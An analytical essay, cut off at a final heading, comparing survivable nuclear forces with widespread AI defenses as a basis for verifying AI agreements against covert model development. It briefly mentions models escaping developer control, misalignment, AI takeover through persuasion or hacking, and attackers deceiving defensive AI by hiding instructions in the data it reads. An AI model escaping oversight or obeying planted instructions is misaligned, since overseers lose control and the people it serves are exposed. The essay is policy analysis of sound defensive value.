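# Could widespread defensive AI do for AI agreements what survivable nuclear forces did for arms control?

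## Why a few hidden warheads could be tolerated

Arms control agreements limit weapons that governments would rather keep, so each government that signs one has to consider that the others may cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could sign nuclear treaties without being sure of finding every hidden warhead, because each kept weapons that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. Could widespread AI defenses in software, biology and infrastructure do the same for an AI agreement, so that a model developed in secret would give its owner too little advantage to matter?

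### Forces that a first strike misses

*The Military Case for Extending the New START Agreement* (Klotz, 2020) describes two ways the United States has tried to prevent nuclear attack since the 1960s. The country has kept forces that can survive a first strike and inflict intolerable damage on the attacker in return, and it has negotiated limits on both sides' weapons. The limits depend on the forces, because a government that knows it can always strike back can tolerate some doubt about what its rival has hidden.

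Strategists call nuclear weapons a *survivable retaliatory force* if a surprise attack cannot destroy them and they can strike back afterwards. Missiles on submarines at sea are the standard example. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why these submarines are hard to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern boats are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. A single boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who finds all but one has still failed to prevent retaliation.

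According to Lalwani, an attacker could defeat a survivable nuclear force by locating and destroying every weapon, cutting the communications that would carry the order to fire, or building missile defenses good enough to stop the retaliation. Whether AI could do any of this is disputed. Extra warheads would help the attacker very little with these tasks, because its problem is mostly finding targets.

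The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) records that New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Suppose a state deploys that many and keeps 400 of them, a number chosen for illustration, on submarines at sea. If its rival strikes first with everything it has and every weapon works, the state loses the 1,150 warheads in silos, at bomber bases and in port, but keeps the 400 at sea. If the rival had also hidden 100 warheads from inspectors, it could hit the same silos and airfields again, but it could not hit submarines whose positions nobody knows. The state would still have its 400 warheads, which are enough to wreck any country.

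A state with 20 warheads, all at sites its rival has mapped, has no such margin. If the rival aims $k$ warheads at each of $N$ targets, and each warhead has probability $p$ of destroying its target, the expected number of survivors is $N(1-p)^k$. With $p = 1/2$, a rival that kept to an equal limit of 20 could aim one warhead at each site and would leave about ten standing. A rival that had hidden 100 more could aim six at each site, leaving an expected $20 \times (1/2)^6 \approx 0.3$, so the state would probably have nothing left to retaliate with. Under a limit of 1,550, the same 100 hidden warheads would add only about 6% to the rival's arsenal, too few to eliminate the other side's ability to retaliate.

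American officials made the large-arsenal argument when New START went to the Senate. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told lawmakers, in a letter obtained by the Associated Press (2010), that Russia would not be able to achieve "militarily significant cheating" under the treaty. If Russia tried, the Pentagon would put submarines and bombers on higher alert and load them with extra warheads, according to a copy of the story posted by Fox News (2015). An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2010) went further and argued that each side would keep a survivable deterrent even if the other broke out of the treaty with hundreds of additional warheads. These arguments came from advocates of ratification, but the example above suggests they were right on this point. New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its numerical limits for another year, without verification, but apparently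 received no formal American answer before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

### How good inspection had to be

If small violations do not change the outcome, inspectors do not have to catch them all. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, set a standard based on this idea during the Senate's hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. If the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, he said, the United States should be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side any benefit (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

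Nitze called this effective verification. Officials in the 1970s had used nearly the same test under the name *adequate verification*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The Reagan administration changed the word because it also wanted to catch violations that did only political harm, though the Service notes that the two standards looked much alike when officials defended treaties before the Senate. "Adequate" is the more accurate word, because the standard requires only that violations large enough to matter militarily be detected in time to respond, and doesn't cover smaller ones.

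According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze told senators in 1988 that the treaty could not guarantee that no missiles were hidden in the Soviet Union. He claimed only that a hidden force large enough to matter would be very costly and risky, and would grow less reliable every year because the Soviets could not flight-test the missiles without revealing them.

Two years later, the INF Treaty faced such a case. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate, and American officials learned that three Eastern European countries held a total of 72. Washington found that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. It kept pressing for the missiles' destruction but declined to delay START, the much larger treaty on long-range weapons, over them. The undeclared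 missiles were an embarrassment, but they could not reach American submarines. By May 1991, Hafemeister reports, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty.

In 1960, the year before he became President Kennedy's science adviser, the engineer Jerome Wiesner worked out how inspection and force size are related. Nobody could measure past production of nuclear material closely, and physical methods alone left an uncertainty of between 50 and 500 large weapons. A treaty that cut each side to a handful of weapons would therefore be reckless, because the error in the count would exceed the permitted force. So Wiesner tied the minimum safe arsenal to the number of missiles a cheater could hide, which depends on the quality of inspection. If inspection is modest, permitted forces have to stay large, and each further cut has to wait until inspection improves.

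The scheme also had a diplomatic purpose. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy and did not want them before disarmament was well under way, while Western governments feared hidden missiles and did not want to disarm before inspection. Wiesner proposed to start with perhaps 200 to 500 missiles on each side and light inspection, then shrink the forces as confidence grew. A side would have to cheat on a very large scale to threaten forces of that size. He estimated that an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles, each with a median miss distance of one mile, for a 90% chance of reducing a protected force of 200 to ten. He warned that such estimates depend heavily on missile accuracy, which was hard to learn and likely to improve.

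Inspection also gets easier as the violation gets bigger. Wiesner's inspectors needed only a good chance of finding at least one hidden missile when there were many. If each hidden missile has a 5% chance of discovery, independently of the rest, inspectors have a 99% chance of finding at least one when there are a hundred, but only about a 10% chance when there are two. If the permitted forces are large, the violations that inspectors are likely to miss are mostly too small to matter. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* applied this to setting limits, saying that a retaliatory force should be big enough that only a violation too large to hide could overwhelm it.

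This approach fails completely if states agree to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center (1997), an American security research institute, concluded that no verification system could confirm that every state had given up its last few weapons, and that governments would have to judge whether they could accept the remaining risk.

### From hidden warheads to hidden models

A *covert AI project* is one party's development of a more capable AI model, hidden from the other parties to an agreement that restricts such development. The worry is that a government would deliberately use the model. The nuclear comparison applies only to deliberate use, because threats of retaliation do not prevent accidents or restrain a model that has escaped its developers' control.

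*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws mostly encouraging conclusions from the nuclear record. The strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, and with enough preparation inspectors could track them much as they have tracked missiles and nuclear material. But Baker also holds that states must be able to catch cheaters quickly and reliably. Where verification is weak, a state is less likely to be caught and has more reason to cheat before the others do.

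That reasoning assumes that cheating brings an advantage. Survivable forces weakened this assumption for nuclear weapons, because a government with 400 warheads at sea has little reason to build more just because its rival may have hidden a few dozen. If nothing comparable exists for AI, Baker's demanding standard applies in full, and an agreement would need something close to the inspection that the Stimson Center thought impossible in a world with no nuclear weapons.

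A small lead in AI may matter more than a small number of warheads. A hidden warhead does what the visible ones do, and the other side has planned for those. A hidden model might find weaknesses in software that no other model can find, so its victims would not know what they had to protect. A new model can also become a threat sooner after its invention than a new weapon can. Wiesner took some comfort from the fact that a new weapon had to be tested and then produced in quantity, which gives inspectors something to see. A state can test a trained model inside the building where it trained it, and can copy it as easily as any other file. Running many copies at once still takes a great many chips, which is why Baker's proposals concentrate on the hardware.

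At the extreme, a covert project could give a government a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals who cannot stop it or retaliate, but it might not get that far. Leads also wear off in a way that warheads do not, because the other side's permitted models may improve. A government that has never tried its model against a real adversary has some of the doubts that Nitze expected the Soviets to have about untested missiles. How much a given lead helps in an attack is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between attacking a power grid and attacking with a virus.

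The *covert lead* is how many months a hidden model is ahead of the best model that defenders can use. The *deployment lag* is the time from when defenders could first find a weakness to when the fix is in place everywhere it is needed. If a hidden model finds a flaw in the software that runs water pumps, and the defenders' best model cannot find it until six months later, the covert lead is six months. If the water companies then take three months to install the fix at every pumping station, the deployment lag is three months. Better models for the defenders shorten the lead but do not by themselves shorten the lag, which depends on maintenance crews, budgets and the willingness to switch a pump off for an afternoon.

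The lag matters for verification because Nitze's definition requires enough time to respond. In 2010 the Pentagon would have responded to Russian cheating by loading warheads it already owned onto submarines it already had. Responding to a covert AI project would mean repairing a whole society's weak points, many of them still unknown, so inspectors would have to raise the alarm much earlier.

### Punishment and denial

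Survivable forces and defenses discourage attack in different ways. The 400 warheads at sea can't stop incoming missiles, but they discourage attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return, which is called *deterrence by punishment*. A repaired water pump may discourage attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, which is called *deterrence by denial*. Lalwani's account of deterrence includes both, since an adversary may hold back because the penalty is too high or because success is too uncertain.

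Nuclear planners mostly regarded strong defenses as a danger. Wiesner wanted any agreement to ban effective anti-missile systems, because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Fifty years later, Gates told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a missile defense able to cancel Russia's nuclear forces would be "enormously destabilizing". The proposal for AI, by contrast, relies on defenses for stability. The two positions are compatible as long as the defenses protect hospitals and pumps without weakening the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a government watching its rival harden everything at once might not be sure that its own deterrent was unaffected.

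Punishment can work even if only a fraction of the force survives. In the example about a quarter did, and a single submarine might have been enough. Denial has to work nearly everywhere that matters. If a hidden model finds a way into 10,000 installations and the defenders close 99% of them in time, 100 are still open, and the harm could be anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe depending on which 100. But denial does not require the victim to know who attacked. Radar can trace a missile to its launch site, whereas after a computer intrusion or an outbreak of disease, a government may not be sure enough who was responsible to punish anyone. Denial also does not require a leader willing to carry out a terrible threat.

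Each side also has to trust the safeguard before a crisis, which was much easier with nuclear weapons. Governments had seen what warheads do to cities and could roughly estimate how many submarines were at sea. With AI, defenders can test their repairs only against the models they have. Only the government running the covert project could test those repairs against its hidden model, so it might learn that the defenses had failed while everyone else still trusted them.

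## The view that widespread defenses can play the same part

The most direct comparison between AI defenses and survivable nuclear forces comes from Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization. In his essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he considers how the United States and China could get through the arrival of *superintelligence*, meaning AI that performs thousands of functions as well as people or far better. He worries that a government might go to war to stop its rival from reaching it first. Other strategists want each power to deter the other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks such threats would make war more likely, and he would rather remove the reasons for attacking.

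### Mazarr's alternative to preventive war

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. Washington would make the promise part of its formal doctrine and be open about its intentions. Under his proposal, the two governments could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest a plan to subjugate the other side. Mazarr doubts that promises alone would be enough, because the two sides trust each other too little, but he thinks they would provide a foundation for further confidence-building measures.

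Mazarr also wants the United States to gather much better intelligence. It would learn as much as it could about AI programs in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse and for models escaping control, and get better at identifying who was behind an attack. He expects this knowledge to become more important than information about foreign armies. The United States would also keep investing in AI models and their use, so that nobody gained a decisive lead over it.

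Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. Some of the work would protect the AI industry by dispersing, concealing and hardening its facilities so that no first strike could destroy them. The rest would cover the whole society, with measures including protection for critical infrastructure, radically better cybersecurity, public training, disaster recovery, and preparations for running services in *degraded mode*, meaning without some of their usual equipment or software.

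Most of this is advice to Washington. But Mazarr wants each side to be confident that the other could not suddenly overpower it, so China would have to make the same promise and build comparable defenses. The United States would have to accept that China was becoming harder to hurt.

Mazarr calls resilience an analogue to guaranteed retaliation, which he regards as the true source of nuclear peace. He wants countries both to harden their systems (denial) and to keep the ability to strike back with many different tools (punishment), so that nobody could expect to get away with an AI attack. A country whose electricity and communications survived the first day of an attack could still respond with its armed forces, its economy and its own hackers.

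The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually. Mazarr expects a thousand small steps, with some fields running well ahead of others. Even a brilliant model would need years to turn many of its advantages into power, because people must validate discoveries and factories must make products. If he is right, a government that is secretly six months ahead would be only a few steps ahead in a few fields. He acknowledges that a single dramatic threshold could change this, and that leaders might act on a mistaken belief that one was near. His reasoning is also weaker for software than for physical goods, since an attack on a computer network needs no factory or clinical trial.

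Mazarr doesn't propose a treaty limiting AI models, so the idea that his defenses would let one work with imperfect inspection is an inference. His advice to keep investing would make such a treaty harder to reach, because a government that stays safe by keeping up with its rival's models can't easily agree to stop improving its own.

### A reason to build defenses anyway

Defenses on this scale would be expensive, and governments might not pay for them just to make a treaty safer. Another RAND paper, Jackson's (2026) *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives them a more selfish reason. Jackson expects accidents and disruptions to become common as firms connect AI to systems that are already complicated. A country's real gain from AI is its benefits minus the damage. Jackson compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint and the years of using it afterwards to a marathon,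 which a country can still win after losing the sprint if AI does it less harm.

Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that suffers 5% less damage than the leader. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year and does the leader 50 units of damage a year, and that the runner-up starts five years later. The leader then gains 50 units a year and the runner-up 52.5, so the runner-up's total gain catches up 105 years after the leader's start. If the damage to the leader is 95 units a year, the leader gains only 5 units a year and the runner-up 9.75, so the runner-up catches up a little over ten years after the leader's start. If the damage is 105 units, the leader loses 5 units a year, while the runner-up gains 0.25 a year once it starts.

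The example helps explain Jackson's claim that resilience becomes more important as AI risk grows more severe, more systemic and more transmissible. If accidents are small and stay where they happen, resilience prevents only small losses. But if they spread through supply chains and shared infrastructure, accidents elsewhere can harm even a country that uses little AI, so it needs protection too. In the worst of his four scenarios, the ability to contain the damage may determine whether a firm or a state survives.

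Jackson writes mainly about accidents and misuse and says little about a rival's hidden model, but some of his measures would help against that too. He wants infrastructure operators to keep manual controls and alternative communications that work without AI, and firms to limit how fast software agents can act and to be able to cut themselves off from outside networks. A water company that keeps manual controls in case its own AI makes a mistake will still have them if a foreign government attacks.

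But an attacker, unlike an accident, will look for the one utility that skipped the work. Jackson describes a related problem that researchers studied after the September 11 attacks. A firm may decide not to spend money on protection if it expects trouble to reach it anyway through less careful firms. Firms would therefore pay for some of the defenses out of self-interest, but the rest would require cooperation between firms or pressure from governments.

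### Protection before danger

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants society to speed up technologies that protect people rather than those that make it easier to attack them. He calls this *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, and set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He also prefers defenses that don't give more power to a central authority. Switzerland is one of his examples, because its mountains helped a country with a very decentralized government to survive among stronger neighbors.

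Buterin applies the idea to physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. He thinks resilient infrastructure is the most underrated, because he expects broken supply chains to cause more deaths in a nuclear war than the initial blast and radiation. For disease, he wants filtered air, early detection and vaccines that communities can make locally. He compares this to how 19th-century engineers defeated cholera by cleaning up the water. For computers, he points to *sandboxing*, which confines a program so it can't reach the rest of the machine.

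He traces the idea to *differential technology development*, the principle that society should promote technologies that favor defense and discourage those that favor offense. The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risks, links the principle to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes its aim as having adequate defenses in place before attackers gain an advantage. For example, the world is much safer if a vaccine against a new virus is developed before the virus itself.

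In his 2023 essay, Buterin wrote much more about promoting defenses than about slowing down anything dangerous. Critics concerned with AI safety replied that superintelligence might be only six years away, too soon for defenses alone to be enough. In *d/acc* (2025) he called this the most compelling argument against his earlier essay and proposed two kinds of restriction. One is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. The stronger one is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorization every week.

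Buterin regards both as stopgaps, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He also doubts that restraint can last without total surveillance, because whoever cheats most, in ways they can plausibly deny, gets ahead. And he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, although he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe. So a pause has to provide time for something more durable, and he wants to use that time to build defenses. His worry about cheating fairly naturally implies that finished defenses would make it less urgent to catch every violation of a pause, though he does not draw that inference himself.

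Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument about time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks making good use of "adaptation buffers" would be more realistic, and less authoritarian, than having governments stop the most capable models from spreading. A buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible, according to the notes for *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Society would use that time to prepare. Toner rejects the argument that governments must stop the spread because AI will soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or build new biological weapons, and enough people would want to do so.

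Buffers help most against people who have to wait for a capability to spread. A government with a covert AI project doesn't have to wait, and it doesn't show publicly what its models can do. Defenders could therefore have a year to prepare for terrorists with an old model but no warning about a rival government with a new one. An agreement might improve their position by holding the best permitted models at roughly the same level for several years. Defenders could then use those models to search the same software repeatedly and repair what they found. A cheater would gain only from abilities that its hidden model had and the permitted models lacked.

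### When more effort favors the defender

Whether repeated searching would favor defenders depends on the *offense-defense balance*, which The Course Correct defines as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost of protecting itself. At 3:1, the attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender. According to the blog, the ratio varies with the countries involved and with what the attacker wants. It can also change with how much both sides spend, even if neither gets ahead.

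Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, growing investment favored the attacker when spending was low and the defender when it was high. They call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains this pattern for software. At first, extra searching mostly helps the attacker find flaws the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds every flaw that can be found, and the attacker has nothing left to exploit.

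In a simplified version with invented numbers, a program has $N = 100$ flaws and each side, searching independently, finds any given flaw with probability $p$. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. An opening is a flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses. Each flaw has probability $p(1-p)$ of being an opening, so the expected number of openings is $Np(1-p)$.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected openings | Chance of at least one opening |
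|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 10% |

As both sides find more of the flaws, the number of openings rises until each side finds half of them, and then it falls. But an attacker who needs only one opening still has a better than even chance when both sides find 99% of the flaws. Defenders would do somewhat better than this if both sides used similar models, because the models would tend to find the same flaws.

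A covert project changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, because only one side improves. Suppose the defenders have found and repaired 99 of 100 flaws, and the hidden AI can find all 100. It has one opening, and however good it is, it can't have more if those 100 flaws are all there are. This is the most hopeful conclusion their model offers for an AI agreement, but it is an inference, since Garfinkel and Dafoe studied the effects of growing investment, not of one side cheating.

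This view holds only if the hidden model finds the same kinds of flaws as everyone else's. If one such flaw remains and the hidden model also recognizes 20 of a kind that no permitted model can detect, it has 21 openings, and another year of searching with permitted models won't remove those 20. So it again matters how far ahead the hidden model is. Programmers also keep writing new software with new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching and repairing.

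### Defenses that need no matching model

Some defenses could work even if the defenders never caught up with the strongest AI. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin saw an inherently unstable balance in containing a powerful AI by making sure that many other companies and countries have one about as good, because the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead very quickly. By 2025 he described the goal of d/acc as technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

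*Formal verification* comes closest to this. A programmer states a precise property, for example that a program never writes outside the memory reserved for it, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the property holds for every possible input. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, so a better model may find a damaging one that the testers missed. A correct proof leaves no input that violates the property, so the defenders' model doesn't have to be as good as the attacker's. It only has to be good enough to write the proof, which may be hard, and a fairly simple program can check the result. In *d/acc* Buterin suggests that formal verification and secure hardware could reduce vulnerability to cyberattacks, potentially including attacks by superintelligent AI. But the proof covers only the stated property, so an attacker can still steal an employee's password or exploit a hardware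 flaw that the programmer's description left out.

An offline backup, such as a copy of a hospital's records on a disk in a locked cupboard, limits how long the damage from an attack lasts rather than keeping the attacker out. No model can erase a disk that isn't connected to any network unless somebody helps it. Manual controls limit disruption to water pumps and electrical switches in a similar way. A better model might still help an attacker stay hidden for months and corrupt the records before the hospital copies them, so the hospital needs older copies as well.

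Air filters catch particles whatever virus they carry, so they can protect people even when defenders don't know what a hidden model has designed. *d/acc* describes an imagined outbreak in 2042 in which filters already in place slow the disease, and air testers, masks and people staying home end it. The attacker's skill still matters, because a skilled attacker could design a more contagious virus. Suppose clean air prevents three quarters of infections. A virus that would otherwise pass from each patient to three others would then pass to 0.75 on average and die out, but one that would have passed to six would pass to 1.5 and keep spreading.

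The covert lead and the deployment lag add up to the *exposure window*, the time during which a weakness found by a hidden model stays open:

$$W = L + D$$

The water-pump flaw described earlier, with a lead $L$ of six months and a lag $D$ of three, stays open for nine months. If the lead grows to 18 months, the window grows to 21. If engineers have already proved the software free of that kind of flaw, there is no window with either lead. If the software still has the flaw but a crew can run the pump by hand, the town goes without water until the crew arrives, perhaps four hours, whether the attacker is six months ahead or 18.

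Submarines protected nuclear forces, since extra warheads did not help a rival find them. Similarly, a hidden model that is better at finding flaws still cannot find one that a proof has ruled out. Buterin does not make this comparison or claim that his defenses would work regardless of a rival's lead. Both are inferences from how the defenses work, and they are stronger for formal verification than for backups and filters. If these defenses covered enough of a country's vital systems, its government could tolerate some doubt about a rival's hidden models.

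The country would still have to finish the work before it needed the protection. Fitting filters and rewriting old software takes years, and a half-protected country is still exposed to attacks on the other half. Buterin also says an AI might take over the world by persuading people, as well as by hacking computers or creating a plague, and he has no equivalent of a proof or a filter for persuasion. One of his remedies, fact-checking notes that appear on social media when users from across the political spectrum approve them, depends on people's judgment, which a more persuasive model might influence directly.

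## The view that defenses will trail the best attacking models

Critics of relying on defensive AI doubt that defenses such as air filters and proven software could cover enough, soon enough, for a government to stop worrying about a rival's hidden model, though few object to the defenses themselves. If the critics are right, a covert AI project would keep its advantage, and an AI agreement would need inspection as strict as Baker recommends. Defenses against a rival's deliberate attack also don't address misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers never intended.

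### Weapons nobody has planned for

A missile submarine's crew could use the same missiles to retaliate for a nuclear strike, an engineered plague or an attack with a previously unknown weapon. Defenses are more specific. An air filter, for example, won't protect a power grid. A government that relies on defenses needs one ready for every kind of attack that a superior model could devise, including kinds its own experts haven't imagined.

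Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and its rival has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%. Now suppose a country faces ten kinds of attack and has a defense against each that works with 95% probability. The chance that all ten hold is $0.95^{10}$, about 60%. Retaliation is nearly certain even with mediocre submarines, but good defenses still leave a 40% chance that something gets through, not counting kinds of attack the defenders didn't think of. Assuming independence makes the submarines look safer than they are, because a new way of detecting one would probably find the rest.

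Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes a more general case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that the urn holds at least one. He considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

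The share of attacks a defense must stop depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people working for a year could build a nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, and thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably end within a few years. A defense that stopped 99 out of 100 such teams would be excellent against the bombs but nearly useless against the germ.

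Bostrom supports narrower measures, such as air filtration and closer monitoring of outbreaks, but warns that they cover only "special subsets of scenarios" and may not last. For general protection he looks to much more intensive policing and global governance, though he leaves open whether their dangers would outweigh the benefits. If a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker, he would want a global authority to dismantle all nuclear weapons and inspect with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary". He would therefore make verification stricter, while proponents of the other view hope to relax it.

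In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an earlier version of the paper. He was skeptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable and worried about relying too much on governance.

Bostrom himself draws a distinction that offers a better reply for an agreement between states. His germ is so dangerous because a few people would release it even at the cost of their own lives. A government with a hidden model normally wants to survive, and it has to consider the other side's nuclear weapons. So defenders may only need to counter attacks that a government could carry out without infecting its own population or provoking retaliation. These are far fewer than all conceivable attacks, but they include untraceable sabotage and attacks on the retaliatory forces themselves.

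Defenders can also layer several defenses against the same attack. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attempts, only 0.8% get through all three. But layers combine this way only within one field. A country with strong network security can still be defeated by a biological virus, and if one such defeat is decisive, its other defenses won't save it.

Even if the coverage argument is right, defenses would still have some value to an agreement. If a country can stop one class of weapon, it has less reason to forbid models that can design that class, so an agreement could set a higher limit on models. The same reasoning counts against relaxing inspections in the expectation that defenses will arrive. Governments can tighten inspections again later, but they may never find every copy of a model that a rival trained in the meantime.

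### When the attacker has the better model

AI has helped defenders most clearly when they have used it first. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how Google used AI to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed it before the faulty version was released. In early-access programs, a developer gives its new model to the people who maintain important software before giving it to everyone else, so that they can look for bugs first. Toner's adaptation buffers also depend on defenders having access first.

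If a rival covertly builds the best model, its hackers can search for software vulnerabilities with it while the maintainers search with the second best, not knowing that anyone is ahead of them.

Differential technology development aims to produce defenses before the threats they counter. Where it can't, Bostrom wants the delay between threat and defense to be as short as possible, so that other measures, or luck, can prevent harm in the meantime. He adds that this approach fails against weapons that would still beat the defenses once both were mature.

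In some fields, a better model than the attacker's might not help the defender much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Defenders in such fields would presumably do even worse if their models trailed the attackers'.

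Defensive work may also help a covert project. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI built for defense may also speed up offense and shift the balance between the two in ways that are hard to predict. Attackers can use the same tools that maintainers use to find software flaws, and a secret project can build on whatever defenders have published.

The best reply is that defenders can make up for a weaker model by using it much more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* treats performance and scale of deployment as separate advantages, and a covert project takes away only the defenders' advantage in performance. Suppose the hidden model finds a given flaw in half of its attempts and the permitted model finds it in 5%. If software firms and governments make 100 independent attempts with the permitted model, their chance of finding the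 flaw is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, over 99%. The cheater can't easily match that scale, because running many copies takes chips that inspectors may notice.

But running the permitted model again won't reveal kinds of flaws it can't detect at all, so scale makes up for a small lead better than for a large one. Scale also makes up for a lead better in software, where another attempt takes a little computing time, than in medicine, where somebody has to test each candidate drug.

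### Thousands of owners and one weakness

No single body decides when a country's computers get repaired, whereas a navy decides when its submarines go to sea. A defense protects a water company only after the company has installed it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage much of America's critical infrastructure. That infrastructure spans 16 sectors, and its systems are so varied and numerous that defending them all well is difficult.

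*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) emphasizes the gap between defenses and attackers. Organizations may not adopt better defensive tools in time, many already struggle with basic security, and attackers need only one weakness. AI might also carry out an attack in minutes, before any human defender could respond.

Murphy and Stone argue that the defenders left behind would be *trailing-edge organizations*, which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install security updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, heavy spending eventually favors the defender, but that is little help to a firm that spends almost nothing on security.

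Many of these firms have been fairly safe so far because skilled hackers are scarce and have more profitable targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each additional attack cheap, and expect most firms to spend more on security only after serious damage. A hostile government is a worse threat because it might attack a small town's water company for reasons other than profit.

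Attackers can also slow repairs by submitting false reports of security flaws. Language models can write plausible ones in seconds, and experts may need hours or days to check them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research that put the cost of this kind of attack at about a thousandth of the cost of defending against it. Automated filters caught only around 62% of the false reports. A government could flood maintainers with such reports before a real attack. Defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run, but attackers can deceive it too, for example by hiding instructions in the data it reads.

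Defenders also have to obey the law. A government usually can't repair a private company's computers without permission, and if its AI disables a hostile system abroad, the other country may treat that as an act of war. But defenders can hire openly, ask the police for help and tell the public what is happening, which a covert project can't do.

The claim that attackers need only one weakness is too simple, because one weakness may get an attacker into a network without letting it do any harm there. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, needed several exploits. Lohn lists the claim among nine common arguments for an offensive advantage, but his nine arguments for the defense include the claim that attackers must penetrate every defense.

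Adequate verification also concerns only violations that matter militarily. If one water utility in a thousand is unprotected, an attack on it leaves one town without water. To gain a decisive advantage, a government would need to succeed in many places at about the same time. That is easier if many owners use the same faulty product, since one flaw then exposes all their systems. But a shared supplier can also repair them all at once, and Murphy and Stone acknowledge that security spending by firms like Apple and Google benefits many of their customers. Those customers must still secure their own homemade software and unusual equipment.

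Some experimental evidence suggests that attackers don't always win. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents into hacking contests in which each side had to attack its opponent while defending its own services. When a defense counted as successful only if those services kept running, the difference between the attackers' and defenders' success rates wasn't statistically significant. The paper's conclusion applies only to such contests, not to old systems in everyday use. Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't show that the two sides are equal. Each AI defender controlled the machines it had to repair, so the contests didn't test what happens when thousands of owners have to act.

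Defenders may not have to get to every weakness before attackers do if they can remove intruders quickly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works out the cheapest defense that deters attacks on AI systems, using a Stackelberg model, in which one side commits first and the other responds. It also finds that shortening break-ins can be valuable even when the defender can't rule them out.

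Suppose an attack costs 100 units, succeeds half the time, and earns the attacker 20 units for each day it stays inside. The attack is worth attempting only if the attacker expects to stay for more than ten days if it gets in. Defenders who could reliably evict intruders after five days would deter it without blocking any more break-ins. This works against spies and thieves, but less well against a government that wants a rival's radar switched off for one hour while its aircraft cross the border.

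### Proving that the defenses work

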